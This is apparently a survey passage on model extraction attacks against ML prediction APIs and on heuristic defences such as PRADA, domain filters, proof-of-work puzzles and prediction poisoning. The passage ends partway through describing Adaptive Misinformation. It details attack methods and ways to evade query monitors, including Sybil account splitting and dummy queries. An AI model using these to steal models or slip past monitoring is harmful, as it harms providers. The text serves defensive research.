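# Model extraction attacks, heuristic defences, and the missing formal guarantees

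## What model extraction is and what was unproven in 2021

Model extraction, or model stealing, means building a copy of a machine learning model from its outputs on chosen inputs. Companies sell access to their models over the internet. A customer sends an input, such as a photograph or a question, and receives an output, such as a label or a paragraph of text. The weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its outputs, stay on the company's servers. An attacker can sign up like any other customer, send thousands of inputs and record the outputs. The attacker then uses them to train a second model that behaves like the first or, in some cases, to calculate the weights directly.

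The model under attack is called the victim model, and the attacker's copy is called the surrogate. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses "target model" and "substitute model" instead, and people who work on language models often say "teacher" and "student". Query access, which theorists call oracle access, is the ability to submit inputs and see outputs without seeing the weights. How much an attacker learns from each query depends on the service. Some services return only a label or a text, while others also return the probability that the model gave to each possible label or next word.

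Since 2016 researchers and companies have proposed many defences. Most rest on experiments in which the designers ran the attacks known at the time and reported that those attacks did worse. New attacks have repeatedly got past these defences. In cryptography, by contrast, the designer of a public-key encryption scheme normally proves that anyone who breaks the scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe to be hard. In 2021 it was an open question whether the owner of a model could have a similar guarantee, and it largely remains one.

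### What attackers want from a copy

*In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) distinguishes two motives for extraction, theft and reconnaissance. A thief wants to stop paying for the service or to make money from the copy, and so cares how well the copy does the job. An attacker doing reconnaissance wants a copy to study, and can search it for inputs that fool the victim model, or for traces of the private data behind that model, without sending the victim model any more queries.

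These motives call for different measures of success. Accuracy is how often the surrogate gives the right answer on the task, and fidelity is how often it gives the same answer as the victim, right or wrong. Jagielski and Papernot illustrate the difference with a victim that separates crosses from dots by a straight line and gets four points wrong. A surrogate whose line runs at a slightly different angle, but leaves the same points on each side, matches all the victim's answers, including the four errors. A surrogate with a better line gets those four points right, so it is more accurate but less faithful. A thief would prefer the more accurate surrogate, while someone planning a further attack would prefer the more faithful one because they also want to copy the victim's mistakes.

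Fidelity is highest in exact recovery, or functionally equivalent extraction, where the surrogate gives the victim's output on every possible input. Training on the victim's answers does not achieve this. Jagielski and Papernot tested it by supposing an attacker who knew the victim's architecture, training procedure and exact training data, which is more than any real attacker would know. They simulated this attacker by running the victim's own training twice. The two runs produced different networks because the random starting weights differed, the training examples arrived in a different random order, and the graphics processors did not repeat their arithmetic identically. Exact recovery therefore needs a method that works out the weights from the outputs instead of training a surrogate to match those outputs.

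### A definition with two conditions

A proof about extraction needs a precise statement of what the attacker is trying to do. Vaikuntanathan, Ozer and Yun (2026), in *Privacy*, give one. The work is the written record of a lecture that the cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan delivered at MIT on 16 April 2026. Let f be the victim, and let L measure a model's average error, or loss, on the kind of input it is meant to handle. Suppose the victim is good, so that L(f) ≤ ε for some small number ε. An attacker with oracle access to f succeeds in stealing it by producing a surrogate g that meets two conditions:

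- **Success:** L(g) ≤ O(ε). The surrogate's loss is within a constant factor of ε, say 2ε or 5ε.
- **Efficiency:** the attack uses far fewer queries than the number of examples needed to train the model from scratch.

Without the efficiency condition, every victim model would count as extractable, because the model was itself learned and an attacker with unlimited queries can always repeat the learning.

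The success condition concerns accuracy, but if the victim is accurate, a surrogate that meets the condition also has high fidelity. In a classification task where each input has one right label, the two models can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. If the victim errs on at most a fraction ε of inputs and the surrogate on at most Cε, they disagree on at most (1 + C)ε. With ε = 0.001 and C = 2, that is 0.3% of inputs. For a victim that errs on 20% of inputs, the same bound is 60%, so a surrogate can meet the accuracy condition and still often disagree with the victim.

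The efficiency condition is more debatable. Jagielski and Papernot point out that labelling a training set is usually expensive, and that an extraction attacker gets the labels from the victim. An attacker who sends as many queries as training would have needed examples saves only the cost of labelling. The MIT definition does not count this as stealing the model, though the owner might well disagree.

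### Random examples and chosen queries

The lecture's simplest example shows where the saving in queries comes from. The inputs are points on a circle, and the victim labels them 1 on one side of a straight line through the centre and 0 on the other. The only unknown is the angle of the line, which the attacker wants to find to within 0.001 radians.

A learner who receives labelled points at random positions on the circle gains almost no information from those far from the line, since many possible lines would label them the same way. To fix the angle to within ε, the learner needs a point within about ε of the line on each side. A random point lands that close with probability proportional to ε, so the learner needs on the order of 1/ε random points, or 1,000 here.

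An attacker with query access can choose the points. The angles 0 and π lie at opposite ends of a diameter, so they have opposite labels, and the label must switch somewhere between them. The attacker queries the midpoint. If its label differs from the one at the left end, the switch is in the left half; otherwise it is in the right half. Each query halves the interval. After 12 halvings its width is π/4096, or about 0.0008, which is narrow enough. The attack takes 12 queries plus one for the label at the starting point. To reach a precision of one millionth, the attacker needs 22 halvings, while the learner with random points needs on the order of a million points.

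The advantage also holds in higher dimensions. With d input features, the victim's boundary is a flat surface that divides the input space into two halfspaces. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) gives a bound of O(d log(1/ε)) queries for an attacker who can make up inputs freely.

Learning theorists call learning from random labelled examples PAC (probably approximately correct) learning. If the learner can instead choose inputs and have the function label them, it is making membership queries. Model extraction is learning with membership queries, where the victim model's owner supplies the labels. Real attackers do not always make full use of their freedom to choose inputs. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared six attacks on language models. Four took their prompts from a fixed pool,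 and only two built their own.

Choosing the inputs can also reduce computing time, sometimes by much more than it reduces the number of queries. In another example from the lecture, the victim holds a secret string s of n bits. Given an input string a, it looks at the positions where s has a 1 and reports whether a has an odd or even number of 1s there, but with some small probability p it gives the wrong answer. Recovering s from random inputs is called Learning Parity with Noise (LPN). A number of examples proportional to n is enough to identify s, because any wrong candidate fits only about half of them, but finding s among the 2ⁿ candidates is hard. The fastest known algorithm takes time of roughly 2 to the power n/log n, and cryptographers assume that no efficient one exists.

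Membership queries make the problem easy. The attacker picks a random string a, asks for its label, flips the i-th bit and asks again. Without noise, the label changes exactly when the i-th bit of the secret is 1. If p is 0.1, each pair of queries gives the correct bit at least 80% of the time, and a majority vote over several pairs makes an error much less likely. For a 128-bit secret, 25 pairs per bit (6,400 queries in total) recover the entire string with a probability of about 98%.

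This attacker sends more queries than the few hundred random examples that a learner with unlimited computing time would need. The efficiency condition, read literally, therefore does not count the attack as stealing, even though the attack makes an infeasible computation easy. To protect a model, a theorem has to limit the attacker's computing time as well as the number of queries.

### Kinds of defence

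Liu and colleagues group ten defences for language models by whether the provider inspects the queries, changes the responses or examines a trained model afterwards. A provider can also make queries more expensive.

Observational defences, as theorists call them, look for query patterns that ordinary customers would not produce, and classify the traffic as benign or extraction. The binary search above would be easy to detect because its queries converge on a single point. These defences must rely on the queries alone, because the provider cannot see what the customer later does with the answers.

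Other defences alter the answers. The provider can round the probabilities, withhold them, add noise, or reword a text so that a model trained on it learns less. Honest customers receive the same degraded answers. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) notes that revealing less information per query slows extraction but makes the model less useful.

A provider can also make extraction harder by charging more, capping the number of queries, or making the customer's computer solve a puzzle before each answer. These measures don't make extraction impossible, but they help if making a copy takes more money and effort than the copy is worth to the attacker. That worth varies from one attacker to another.

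Finally, an owner can try to identify a copy after it has been made. One way is to watermark the victim by training it to give unusual answers to a few secret inputs, then try those inputs on a suspect model. For text, the owner can instead hide a statistical signal in the responses, hoping that a surrogate will learn it during training. Dataset inference works without a planted signal, using the victim's training data to test whether the suspect model derives from the victim.

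These identification methods do not prevent copying. By the time the owner can run the test, the attacker has the surrogate and may be using it in private, where no one can test it. A positive result is evidence for a lawsuit or a complaint, and Jagielski and Papernot compare the approach to digital rights management for music and films. The test can also fail to provide that evidence, because attackers can sometimes remove a watermark or make it ineffective, as *Proof-of-Learning* observes. Liu and colleagues therefore report whether a copy is detected separately from how good it is. An owner may recognise a surrogate that still works well.

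### Tests and theorems

Nearly all of these defences are heuristic, meaning that they are supported by tests against known attacks but not by a proof that covers all attacks of a stated kind. A defence that stops every attack anyone has tried may still be very useful to a company, particularly against attackers who only run published code. But the tests cover only attackers who behave as the testers did.

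An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs with the defence in mind. Liu and colleagues ran two against hidden signals in text. Before training the surrogate, they used software to paraphrase the victim's responses in one attack and to translate them from English into French and back in the other. Neither attack required the secret key behind the signal, but rewriting that weakened the signal could also make the surrogate less capable and less faithful. Defences against extraction also varied in effectiveness from one attack to another, so success against one attack did not reliably predict success against the next. Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024) found in *ModelGuard* that earlier methods of altering classifiers' answers failed against adaptive attacks.

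A formal guarantee would cover every attacker within set limits, including those using methods nobody has thought of. It would be a theorem stating, roughly, that no attacker who sends at most q queries and computes for at most time t can produce a surrogate with loss below δ, except with negligible probability. Most such theorems would rest on an assumption, such as that LPN is hard. If someone found a fast algorithm for LPN, the guarantee would no longer hold, but until then a successful attack within the limits would itself be a mathematical breakthrough.

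Some proofs about extraction existed by 2020. Jagielski and Papernot report a proof that functionally equivalent extraction is hard for worst-case neural networks. "Worst-case" here means that some networks are hard to copy exactly. The network a company has trained may not be one of them, and a thief seldom needs an exact copy anyway. Jagielski and Papernot also thought that extraction aimed at accuracy or fidelity might be impossible to prevent for some models, given enough queries and a victim model that answers accurately. They called defence an open problem.

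### The question in 2021

On 15 August 2021, cryptographers and machine learning researchers met at a workshop on privacy-preserving machine learning affiliated with the CRYPTO conference. The workshop's programme, PPML (2021), lists model stealing among the topics for contributions. Vaikuntanathan's invited talk was titled "Secure Computation and PPML: Progress and Challenges". Secure computation lets several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. The programme includes abstracts for the other invited talks but only a title for his, which does not mention extraction. His documented treatment of the subject is his 2026 lecture.

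Nicolas Papernot, also an invited speaker, did address the wider problem in his abstract. He argued that machine learning has many weaknesses largely because its algorithms are designed without considering security and privacy, and he proposed borrowing ideas from cryptography. Model ownership was one of his examples.

A shorter talk at the workshop showed that a scheme can have a formal definition of privacy and still fail to meet it. The scheme, NeuraCrypt, was designed to protect data rather than models. It encoded a sensitive dataset so that others could train models on the encoded version while learning little about the original. Nicholas Carlini and five colleagues perfectly solved the public challenge that NeuraCrypt's designers had set, and showed that the scheme did not satisfy the formal privacy definitions in the designers' own paper. Their attack began with an advantage of only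 1% and amplified it step by step into a complete break.

*Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, version dated 17 September 2021) contains the clearest statement from that year about the missing proofs for model extraction. The paper is about learning a function while someone else observes the queries, and it treats extraction as one application. It describes providers who monitor queries to tell benign clients from malicious ones, and says that a cat-and-mouse sequence of attacks and defences had followed, with no rigorous guarantees "for neither cat nor mouse". A guarantee for the provider, the cat, would be a proof that no attacker within stated limits could extract the model without the monitor noticing, while one for the attacker would be a proof that some attack gets past every monitor of a given kind.

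The remark comes from a passage about query monitoring and would be too harsh if applied to all theory of extraction. Theorists could already count the queries needed to copy simple models such as halfspaces, and Canetti and Karchmer themselves credit *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* with beginning to formalise the link between extraction and membership queries. But no one had proved that a defence could protect a model in commercial use while leaving it useful to customers.

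Karchmer studied whether such a theorem was possible in *The Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction* (2022). *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023) gave a partly negative answer for defences that monitor queries, assuming that LPN is hard. The gap remained for extraction in general. In a 2025 survey, Zhao and colleagues judged the existing theory insufficient to quantify how far an attacker working under given constraints can copy a model.

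## Defences that watch the queries

A provider that only inspects queries can still return exact answers, so honest customers lose nothing unless the detector mistakes them for attackers. From 2017 onwards, researchers proposed a series of such detectors. They worked against the attacks they were designed for, but they relied on assumptions about attackers that turned out to be wrong or easy for attackers to violate.

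### Measuring how much of a tree a client has seen

An early pair of detectors protected decision trees. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of threshold tests, such as whether an applicant's income is above $40,000, until it reaches a leaf that holds the label. Each leaf covers a box-shaped region of possible inputs, and an attacker who knows all the boxes knows the whole tree. Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues (2017), in *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm*, proposed two monitors that estimate how much of the tree a client's queries have revealed. (MLaaS stands for machine learning as a service.)

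The first monitor trains a tree of its own on the client's queries and the answers to them. It then compares this tree with the owner's on a validation set S, a sample of labelled inputs that the owner supplies. For a tree T, the measure is information gain:

IG(S, T) = H(S) − Σ (|Sₗ| / |S|) · H(Sₗ)

Here H is entropy, which is high when a set contains an even mix of labels and zero when all its labels are the same. Sₗ is the part of S that lands in leaf l. The client's "extraction status" is the gain of the monitor's tree as a percentage of the gain of the owner's tree. If the owner's tree gains 0.8 bits and the monitor's gains 0.4, the status is 50%. The owner receives a warning once the status passes a chosen threshold.

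The second monitor stores much less. For each leaf, it keeps only the lowest and highest value of each feature among the client's queries that land there, which define a smaller box inside the leaf's box. Suppose a leaf covers ages 20 to 60 and incomes up to $100,000, and it receives two queries, one aged 30 with $20,000 and one aged 50 with $70,000. The client's box spans half the age range and half the income range, or a quarter of the leaf. The monitor adds up the volumes of these boxes for each class, divides by the volume of the class, and gives common classes more weight.

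Kesarwani and colleagues tested both monitors on decision trees hosted by BigML, a commercial service, using random queries and a path-finding attack that Florian Tramèr and colleagues published in 2016. The second monitor's status more closely tracked the agreement between the attacker's copy and the victim model, but it handles only numerical features.

These tests included only attackers. The monitors assume that an attacker covers more of the input space than an honest customer does. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, objected that an honest customer may also explore large parts of it, and that the false alarm rate was unknown. They added that the approach does not carry over to neural networks, which separate classes with highly curved boundaries instead of dividing the input space into boxes.

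### PRADA: testing the distances between queries

PRADA, a detector that Juuti and colleagues designed, examines the distances between a client's queries and makes no assumptions about the type of model. Distances between random points in a bounded space roughly follow a normal distribution, and Juuti and colleagues expected distances between honest queries to do the same.

The attacks of the time produced a different pattern. An attacker typically started with a few real images and made synthetic ones through small, calculated changes. In an attack by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues, the attacker shifts every pixel of an earlier image up or down by the same amount, in the direction that makes the surrogate less sure of the image's label. With 28 × 28 pixels and a step of 0.1, the new image lies about 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 from the old one, whatever the starting image. Hundreds of such queries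 produce a tall spike in the distribution of distances.

PRADA looks for this kind of irregularity in four steps:

1. The victim classifies the new query, and PRADA measures its distance to the client's stored queries of the same class. For images, this is the Euclidean distance between pixel values.
2. PRADA adds the smallest of these distances to a list, D. To save memory, it stores the query itself only if this distance is above a threshold for the class, which leaves out near-duplicates.
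3. Once D holds more than 100 distances, PRADA discards those more than three standard deviations from the mean and applies the Shapiro-Wilk test to the rest. The test produces a number W between 0 and 1, and a low W means a poor fit to a normal distribution.
4. If W is below a detection threshold δ, PRADA raises an alarm. The provider can then block the client or start sending wrong answers.

Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on a classifier of handwritten digits and one of German traffic signs. They ran the attacks by Tramèr's and Papernot's groups and two new attacks of their own, T-RND and COLOR. The table gives the number of queries each attack had sent when PRADA detected it.

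| Victim and threshold δ | Tramèr | Papernot | T-RND | COLOR | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.96 | 5,560 | 120 | 130 | not run | 0% |
| Traffic signs, 0.87 | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 550 | 0% |
| Traffic signs, 0.90 | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 480 | 0.6% |
| Traffic signs, 0.94 | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 440 | 0.1% (one scenario left out) |

PRADA raised most of its alarms soon after the attacker switched to calculated queries. Papernot's attack on the digit classifier, which used 1,600 queries in full, began with 100 real images, and PRADA detected it 20 queries later. Tramèr's attack went undetected for longer because it began with 5,000 random queries, but it was also slow to extract neural networks.

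T-RND got past the two lower thresholds on traffic signs because its large steps produced distances that happened to resemble those between real photographs of signs. A threshold of 0.94 caught it, but also set off many false alarms for one of the honest clients that Juuti and colleagues simulated. This client was a self-driving car that photographs the same sign 30 times as it approaches, and it triggered the alarms because its queries lie close together, much like an attacker's. The 0.1% in the table excludes this client. Juuti and colleagues accepted that PRADA might not be reliable in every setting.

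The PRADA paper also considers an adaptive attacker who knows δ and sends dummy queries so that the distances between queries follow a bell curve. It estimates that evading PRADA this way would take three to ten times as many extra queries as the original attack used. This is a lower bound, because the paper simulated the distances without making real images at those distances, and several simple ways of making such images failed.

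### Knockoff Nets: copying with ordinary photographs

Juuti and colleagues described the attackers of the time as people who lacked a large stock of natural images and had to synthesise their queries. *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2018) considers an attacker who can instead download photographs from the internet, but who knows nothing about the victim's architecture or training data, or even what its output classes mean.

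The attacker first sends the victim photographs from a large public collection, such as the 1.2 million images of ImageNet, and records the probabilities it gives to each class. The attacker then further trains a network that someone else has trained on ImageNet, so that it reproduces these probabilities. The photographs need not show what the victim recognises. A bird classifier given a picture of a sofa still spreads its probabilities over 200 bird species, and those probabilities carry information about the shapes and colours it responds to.

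The attacker can pick photographs at random or use an algorithm that learns which categories are worth querying. The algorithm favours categories that the victim classifies confidently, since these are probably close to its training data, and categories where the surrogate's predictions still differ from the victim's. A further reward for variety keeps the algorithm from querying a single category repeatedly. Orekondy and colleagues also made what they considered a reasonable copy of a popular commercial image analysis service for as little as $30.

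Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, repeated the attack with 100,000 ImageNet photographs. Their copy of a bird classifier reached 70.9% accuracy, against 77.2% for the victim. For traffic signs, the figures were 94.8% and 98.1%, although none of the sign classes is among ImageNet's labels. The attack was weaker when the victim was a small network trained from scratch. A copy of one such traffic sign classifier reached only 54.5%, against 91.5% for the victim.

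PRADA does not react to these queries because the photographs are not spaced at fixed distances from one another, so there is no spike to find. *D-ADD* (2025) later tested PRADA by querying a digit classifier with pictures of clothing, and a classifier for one general photograph collection with photographs from another. PRADA was insensitive to both attacks. Juuti and colleagues had themselves found that natural images were more efficient for extraction than synthetic ones, so attackers lost no efficiency by switching to queries that PRADA could not detect.

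### Rejecting queries from outside the domain

Knockoff Nets sends queries that can expose the attack, because few honest customers send images unrelated to the model's task, such as pictures of sofas to a bird classifier. Atli and colleagues, including several of PRADA's designers, built a filter to detect such queries. They took a network pre-trained on ImageNet, kept its weights fixed, and replaced the last layer with a simple classifier that separates the victim's own training images from 90,000 ImageNet photographs. The filter checks each query separately before it reaches the model.

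The filter worked very well for specialised models. For classifiers of traffic signs and retina scans, it recognised 99% of the attacker's photographs and let through 99% of honest queries. The results were nearly the same when the attacker used OpenImages, which the filter had not been trained on. For the bird classifier both rates were 93%, so the filter would wrongly reject 7% of honest queries. It was close to useless for a classifier of 256 everyday object types, where it caught 63% of the attacker's photographs and rejected 44% of honest ones. ImageNet shows many of the same objects, so the two sets of images are hard to tell apart.

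The filter assumes that the attacker does not know what the model is for. Atli and colleagues took this assumption from Knockoff Nets, which used it to show how little an attacker needs to know. The assumption is implausible for real attackers, because a provider has to tell customers what its model does. Someone who wants to copy a bird classifier can collect photographs of birds from search engines, public datasets or data vendors. Those photographs look like a customer's queries and also produce a better copy.

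Atli and colleagues themselves concluded that the filter can do no better than chance if the attacker's images come from roughly the same distribution as the victim's training data. They argued that the same limit applies to every method that looks for out-of-domain queries. In 2023, Karchmer proved mathematical limits on query monitoring. In the 2025 talk *Model Stealing Attacks and Defenses*, Asokan still described detecting a strong but realistic attacker as "difficult/impossible". Asokan, who helped design both PRADA and the filter, recommended deterring thieves by proving ownership of stolen models.

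### One attacker with many accounts

PRADA is also vulnerable to Sybil attacks, in which one attacker poses as many clients. PRADA keeps a separate list of distances for each client, so it doesn't analyse the attacker's queries together.

PRADA runs its test only when a client's list holds more than 100 distances, so an attacker who sends 100 queries from each account is never tested. Papernot's attack on the traffic sign classifier takes 6,680 queries, or 67 accounts, and Knockoff Nets with 100,000 photographs would take 1,000 accounts. The attacker can also use fewer accounts by sending each synthetic image and the image it was made from through different accounts. The distance between those two images causes the spike that reveals the attack, and neither account's list would contain it. Juuti and colleagues conceded that enough accounts would defeat PRADA.

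Pooling the queries of several clients seems the natural remedy, and Kesarwani and colleagues had already tried it for decision trees. They simulated ten clients who each ran Tramèr's attack, and the monitor looked for the group whose combined queries revealed the most. After 1,000 queries from each client, the extraction status was 28% for the best single client, 51% for the best group of three and 69% for the best group of five. With a warning threshold of 50%, both groups would have triggered a warning, but no client would have done so alone.

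Finding such a group among thousands of clients is harder, because ten clients form 252 groups of five, but 10,000 form about 8 × 10¹⁷. Kesarwani and colleagues therefore built the group greedily, adding at each step the client who raises the combined status most. Among 10,000 clients, this takes about 50,000 comparisons. A more serious problem is that a high combined status does not prove collusion. Five honest strangers with different interests may also cover much of the tree between them, and the simulation did not test how often this would happen because it included no honest clients.

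A filter that judges each query separately, such as the one by Atli and colleagues, works the same however many accounts an attacker uses. But it has to act on a single query, which is why theirs rejects 7% of bird photographs from honest clients. A provider could reduce false accusations by waiting until a client has sent many suspicious queries, but the defence would then depend on accounts again.

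Atli and colleagues also considered charging customers in advance for more than 100,000 queries. This would make opening many accounts uneconomic, but would shut out customers who cannot pay. Identity checks and rate limits also inconvenience honest customers, and Atli and colleagues thought they would only slow an attacker down. Networks of accounts later became a practical problem for commercial chatbot providers.

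### Making clients work for each answer

If a detector cannot reliably identify attackers, a provider may prefer a defence that does not need to identify them. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) proposed answering every query exactly, but only after the client's computer has solved a puzzle. Clients whose queries reveal more must solve harder puzzles.

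The puzzle comes from HashCash, a scheme against spam and overload attacks. The server sends a challenge, and the client must find a string to append to it so that a hash function turns the result into a number beginning with k zero bits. A hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that the client can only proceed by trial and error, which takes 2ᵏ attempts on average. The server can check the solution with a single hash. Each additional zero doubles the client's expected work, so the server can adjust how much work it demands by changing k.

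Dziedzic and colleagues set the amount of computation required for each query using a measure from differential privacy, a mathematical framework for limiting what a system's outputs reveal about any one record in its training data. The measure comes from PATE, a method in which the owner divides the training data among many "teacher" models (250 in the tests on digits) and lets them vote on each query. The privacy cost is low when almost all the teachers agree, because no single part of the data decides the answer, and high when the vote is close, because a few records could change the result.

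PATE normally adds random noise to the vote counts. The privacy cost depends on how likely the noise is to change the winner, and an upper bound on that probability is

½ Σ erfc((n* − nᵢ) / 2σ)

where n* is the number of votes for the winner, nᵢ the number for another class i, σ the amount of noise, and erfc a standard function that falls quickly towards zero. Take 250 teachers, two classes and σ = 10. With a vote of 240 to 10, the probability is practically zero. With 130 to 120, it is about 24%. Teachers trained on digits tend to agree about a digit and disagree about a photograph of a dog, so strange queries usually cost more.

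The server adds up these costs for each account and compares the total with what an honest customer would have accumulated after the same number of queries. The time needed to solve the puzzle grows exponentially with the difference.

Dziedzic and colleagues tested the system on four image datasets and against eight attacks. They reported that it increased the computation required by up to 100 times for attackers and less than twice for ordinary users. Some individual increases were larger. For example, the time needed for Knockoff Nets rose 289-fold on handwritten digits, though only 40-fold on photographs of house numbers. The following results are for CIFAR-10, a dataset of animals and vehicles on which the victim was 95.6% accurate.

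| Client | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 9,000 | 148 s | 182 s | 65.7% |
| MixMatch | 8,000 | 132 s | 163 s | 91.7% |
| Knockoff Nets | 30,000 | 494 s | 86,185 s | 87.8% |
| DataFree | 20 million | 322,000 s | 2,950,000 s | 87.2% |

The attacker with unrelated photographs (Knockoff Nets) needs 174 times as long as before, and the one with purely synthetic images (DataFree) needs 34 days instead of four. But the Knockoff Nets attack still takes only 86,185 seconds, or about one day of computing. That would discourage a casual thief but is unlikely to deter a company that wants a valuable model.

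MixMatch is the most damaging case for the defence. It uses images from the victim's domain and learns from 8,000 answers plus 8,000 images that it never sends to the victim. The defence increases its time by 24%, compared with 23% for the ordinary user, and it still produces the best copy in the table. The defence works only if attackers lack images from the right domain, an assumption that had already failed for the filter by Atli and colleagues. Dziedzic and colleagues reply that such images may be hard to collect. That is plausible for rare medical scans, but much less so for birds or traffic signs.

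Even without such data, an attacker might avoid the extra work by predicting how much each image would require. Dziedzic and colleagues tested this with a variant of the privacy measure, letting the attacker choose the ImageNet photographs that required the least work. On house numbers, the attack then took 254 seconds, slightly less than an ordinary user's 257, and the surrogate was 88.3% accurate. On the digits and CIFAR-10, this selection cut the attack time only by about half.

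Splitting queries across many accounts weakens this defence too. Dziedzic and colleagues argue that an attacker still has to solve puzzles on every account, but when the work grows exponentially, splitting the queries reduces the total. If the work doubled with each unit of excess cost, ten units on one account would require 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the base work, while one unit on each of ten accounts would require 20 times the base work in total. They suggest setting the puzzle difficulty for each query separately, without regard to the account's history, but leave testing this to future work.

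The system uses differential privacy but does not have its mathematical guarantee. PATE's guarantee depends on the noise in the votes, and Dziedzic and colleagues release the victim's exact predictions. They use the privacy loss only to set how much computation a client must do to receive those predictions.

Adding the noise would not solve the problem, because differential privacy protects the individual records in the training data, while an extraction attacker wants the function that the model learned from all of them. A model can protect the records and still be copied. PATE trains a "student" model on the teachers' answers, and it succeeds when the student is accurate and the privacy loss is low. Dziedzic and colleagues themselves compare this student to the attacker's surrogate. A guarantee against extraction would require a proof that every set of queries good enough to copy the model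 incurs a high privacy loss, and MixMatch is a counterexample.

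## Defences that alter the answers

A provider that cannot tell attackers from customers can give everyone less information. Early prediction services returned a label and confidence scores, which are the probabilities the model gave each class. These scores were very useful to attackers, so researchers tried rounding, withholding and falsifying them. Since 2024 some of these defences have come with theorems, but none of the theorems limits how good the attacker's copy can be.

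### Solving for the weights

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that exact scores can reduce extraction to school algebra. Its simplest target is a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of d input features, z = w·x + β, and turns it into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). An attacker who sees p can recover z = ln(p/(1 − p)). Each answer therefore gives one linear equation in the d weights and the constant β, so d + 1 independent queries are enough to find them all.

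Take a model with two inputs, secret weights of 2 and 0.5, and a constant of −1. The attacker needs three queries:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Score returned | ln(p/(1 − p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.2689 | −1.0 | β = −1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.7311 | 1.0 | w₁ + β = 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | w₂ + β = −0.5 |

Subtracting the first equation from the other two gives w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0.5. The number of queries does not depend on the size of the training set. On a range of public datasets, Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and their copies agreed with the victim models on every input they tested.

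The researchers also trained models in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML and attacked them through the ordinary customer interface. Copying a classifier of handwritten digits on Amazon took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and cost $0.07. Copying a model of census data took 1,485 queries and cost $0.15, partly because they first had to work out how Amazon preprocessed the inputs. On BigML, they copied a decision tree for credit risk with 1,150 queries, using the precise confidence value to identify each leaf. All these copies matched the original models on 100% of tested inputs.

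The equations for a neural network are non-linear, so an attacker has to solve them approximately. For a small network with 2,225 unknown parameters, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the victim more than 99.9% of the time.

### Rounding and removing the scores

Rounding the answers removes less information than one might expect. If the service in the example above rounds to two decimals, it returns 0.27, 0.73 and 0.38. From these, the attacker calculates weights of about 1.99 and 0.505 and a constant of about −0.995, which is still a very good copy.

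Tramèr and colleagues found much the same for regression models with several classes. Rounding to four or five decimals had no effect, and BigML already rounded to five. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still did far better than attacks that used only labels. Rounding protected decision trees better because it made different leaves share the same score. With three or four decimals, the attack did much worse on four of the six classification trees.

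A service can also return only the label. The attacker must then search for the boundary between classes, as in the example of the circle. Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek published an attack in 2005 that does this for linear classifiers. Tramèr and colleagues found that it needed about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as the equation-solving attack. They also trained a surrogate, queried the points it was least sure about, and retrained it. With 827 queries on average, this surrogate agreed with the victim on over 99% of inputs.

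With an average of 108,200 labels, an attacker could build a copy of a small neural network that agreed with the original on 99.2% of test data. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that collecting that many labels would be cheaper than paying for the service. Withholding scores therefore made extraction much more expensive but did not prevent it, and later attacks recovered even the weights of deep networks from labels alone.

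Returning only labels also hurts honest customers. A clinic, for example, could not tell which scans the model is unsure about and send them to a doctor. The next defences kept the scores but made them misleading.

### Misleading the attacker without misleading customers

*Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) defines the provider's problem as minimising the surrogate's accuracy while keeping the victim's accuracy on honest inputs above a threshold T. Customers who use the scores also need a limit on how much the defence changes them. A common measure of this change is the ℓ1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes in the scores, which ranges from 0 (no change) to 2 (all the probability moved to other classes).

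Orekondy and colleagues, the designers of Knockoff Nets, proposed a defence called Prediction Poisoning. It returns a mixture of the true scores f(x) and a misleading set of scores η:

y′ = (1 − α) f(x) + αη

Suppose the true scores are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and η is (0, 0, 1). With α = 0.3, the customer receives (0.49, 0.14, 0.37). The top label is still correct, and the ℓ1 distance from the true scores is 0.54. With α = 0.5, the customer receives (0.35, 0.10, 0.55), and the top label is wrong.

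Prediction Poisoning chooses η to misdirect the surrogate's training. A network learns in small steps. Each step moves its weights in a direction set by the gradient, which is calculated from the gap between the network's current output and the answer it should give. The defence looks for the η that turns this direction as far as possible from the one the true scores would produce. The provider does not have the attacker's network, so it does the calculation on a stand-in network with random weights.

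This search was heuristic. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) replaced it with gradient redirection, an algorithm that provably finds the best perturbation for a similar objective. The proof does not show that a surrogate trained on the altered scores will be inaccurate. In tests reported in *MISLEADER* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), gradient redirection reduced the accuracy of a surrogate trained on scores from 87.4% to 79.3%. With a different attack that used only labels, the surrogate's accuracy was 84.3% with the defence and 84.7% without it.

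Prediction Poisoning alters everyone's answers. *D-ADD* points out that such a defence has to stay mild to remain useful to honest customers, which limits the protection it gives. Adaptive Misinformation, Kariyappa and Qureshi's own defence, avoids this by altering only the answers to unfamiliar inputs. It has three parts:

- **A detector.** If the victim's highest probability for an input is below a threshold τ, the detector treats the input as unfamiliar. The owner also trains the victim to be unsure about a separate collection of unrelated images.
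- **A misinformation model.** The owner trains a second network to give low probability to the correct class.
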